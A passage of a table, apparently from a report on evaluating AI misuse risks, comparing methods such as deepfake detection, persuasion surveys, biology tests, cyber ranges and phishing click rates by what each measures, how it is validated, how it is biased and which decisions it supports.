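| People's detection of fakes | Whether the target could recognise a fake | Attempts to pass real identity checks | Overstates detection when nobody expects a fake; unrelated to harm that needs no deception | Identity checks and payment rules, but not bans on sexual deepfake apps |
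| Software detection of fakes | Whether a screening system could recognise a fake | Media collected from circulation | Overstates accuracy on new generators, shared files and rare fakes | Choosing items for human review, but not automatic removal |
| Persuasion survey | Change in the target's beliefs | Petition experiments and the eight-week covert trial | Overstates effects on the wider public; can miss mobilization of supporters | Choosing models and uses for field trials |
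| Written biology test | Whether a model can provide help | Novice trial in a wet laboratory | Overstates what novices can do with the model | Ruling danger out when a well-tested model scores low; otherwise, starting precautions and trials |
| Wet-laboratory trial | Whether people can use the help, and part of the act | None, because no known attack provides a comparison | Unknown; older models understate the danger and equipped laboratories overstate success | Strengthening safeguards after a clear gain, but not removing them after a null result |
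| Cyber range | Help from the model, the act and part of reaching a target | Recorded intrusions, such as the 2025 espionage campaign | Overstates success against active defenders; understates what attackers can do with human help | Limits on access and tighter security before release |
| Rating of a model's help with fraud | Whether a model can provide help | Police investigations that look for AI use | Understates the effect of running many frauds at once | Safeguards against bulk misuse |
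| Phishing click rate | The target's first response | Reported thefts traced back to the message | Overstates losses per message; misses growth in the number of messages | Email filtering and separate confirmation of payments |
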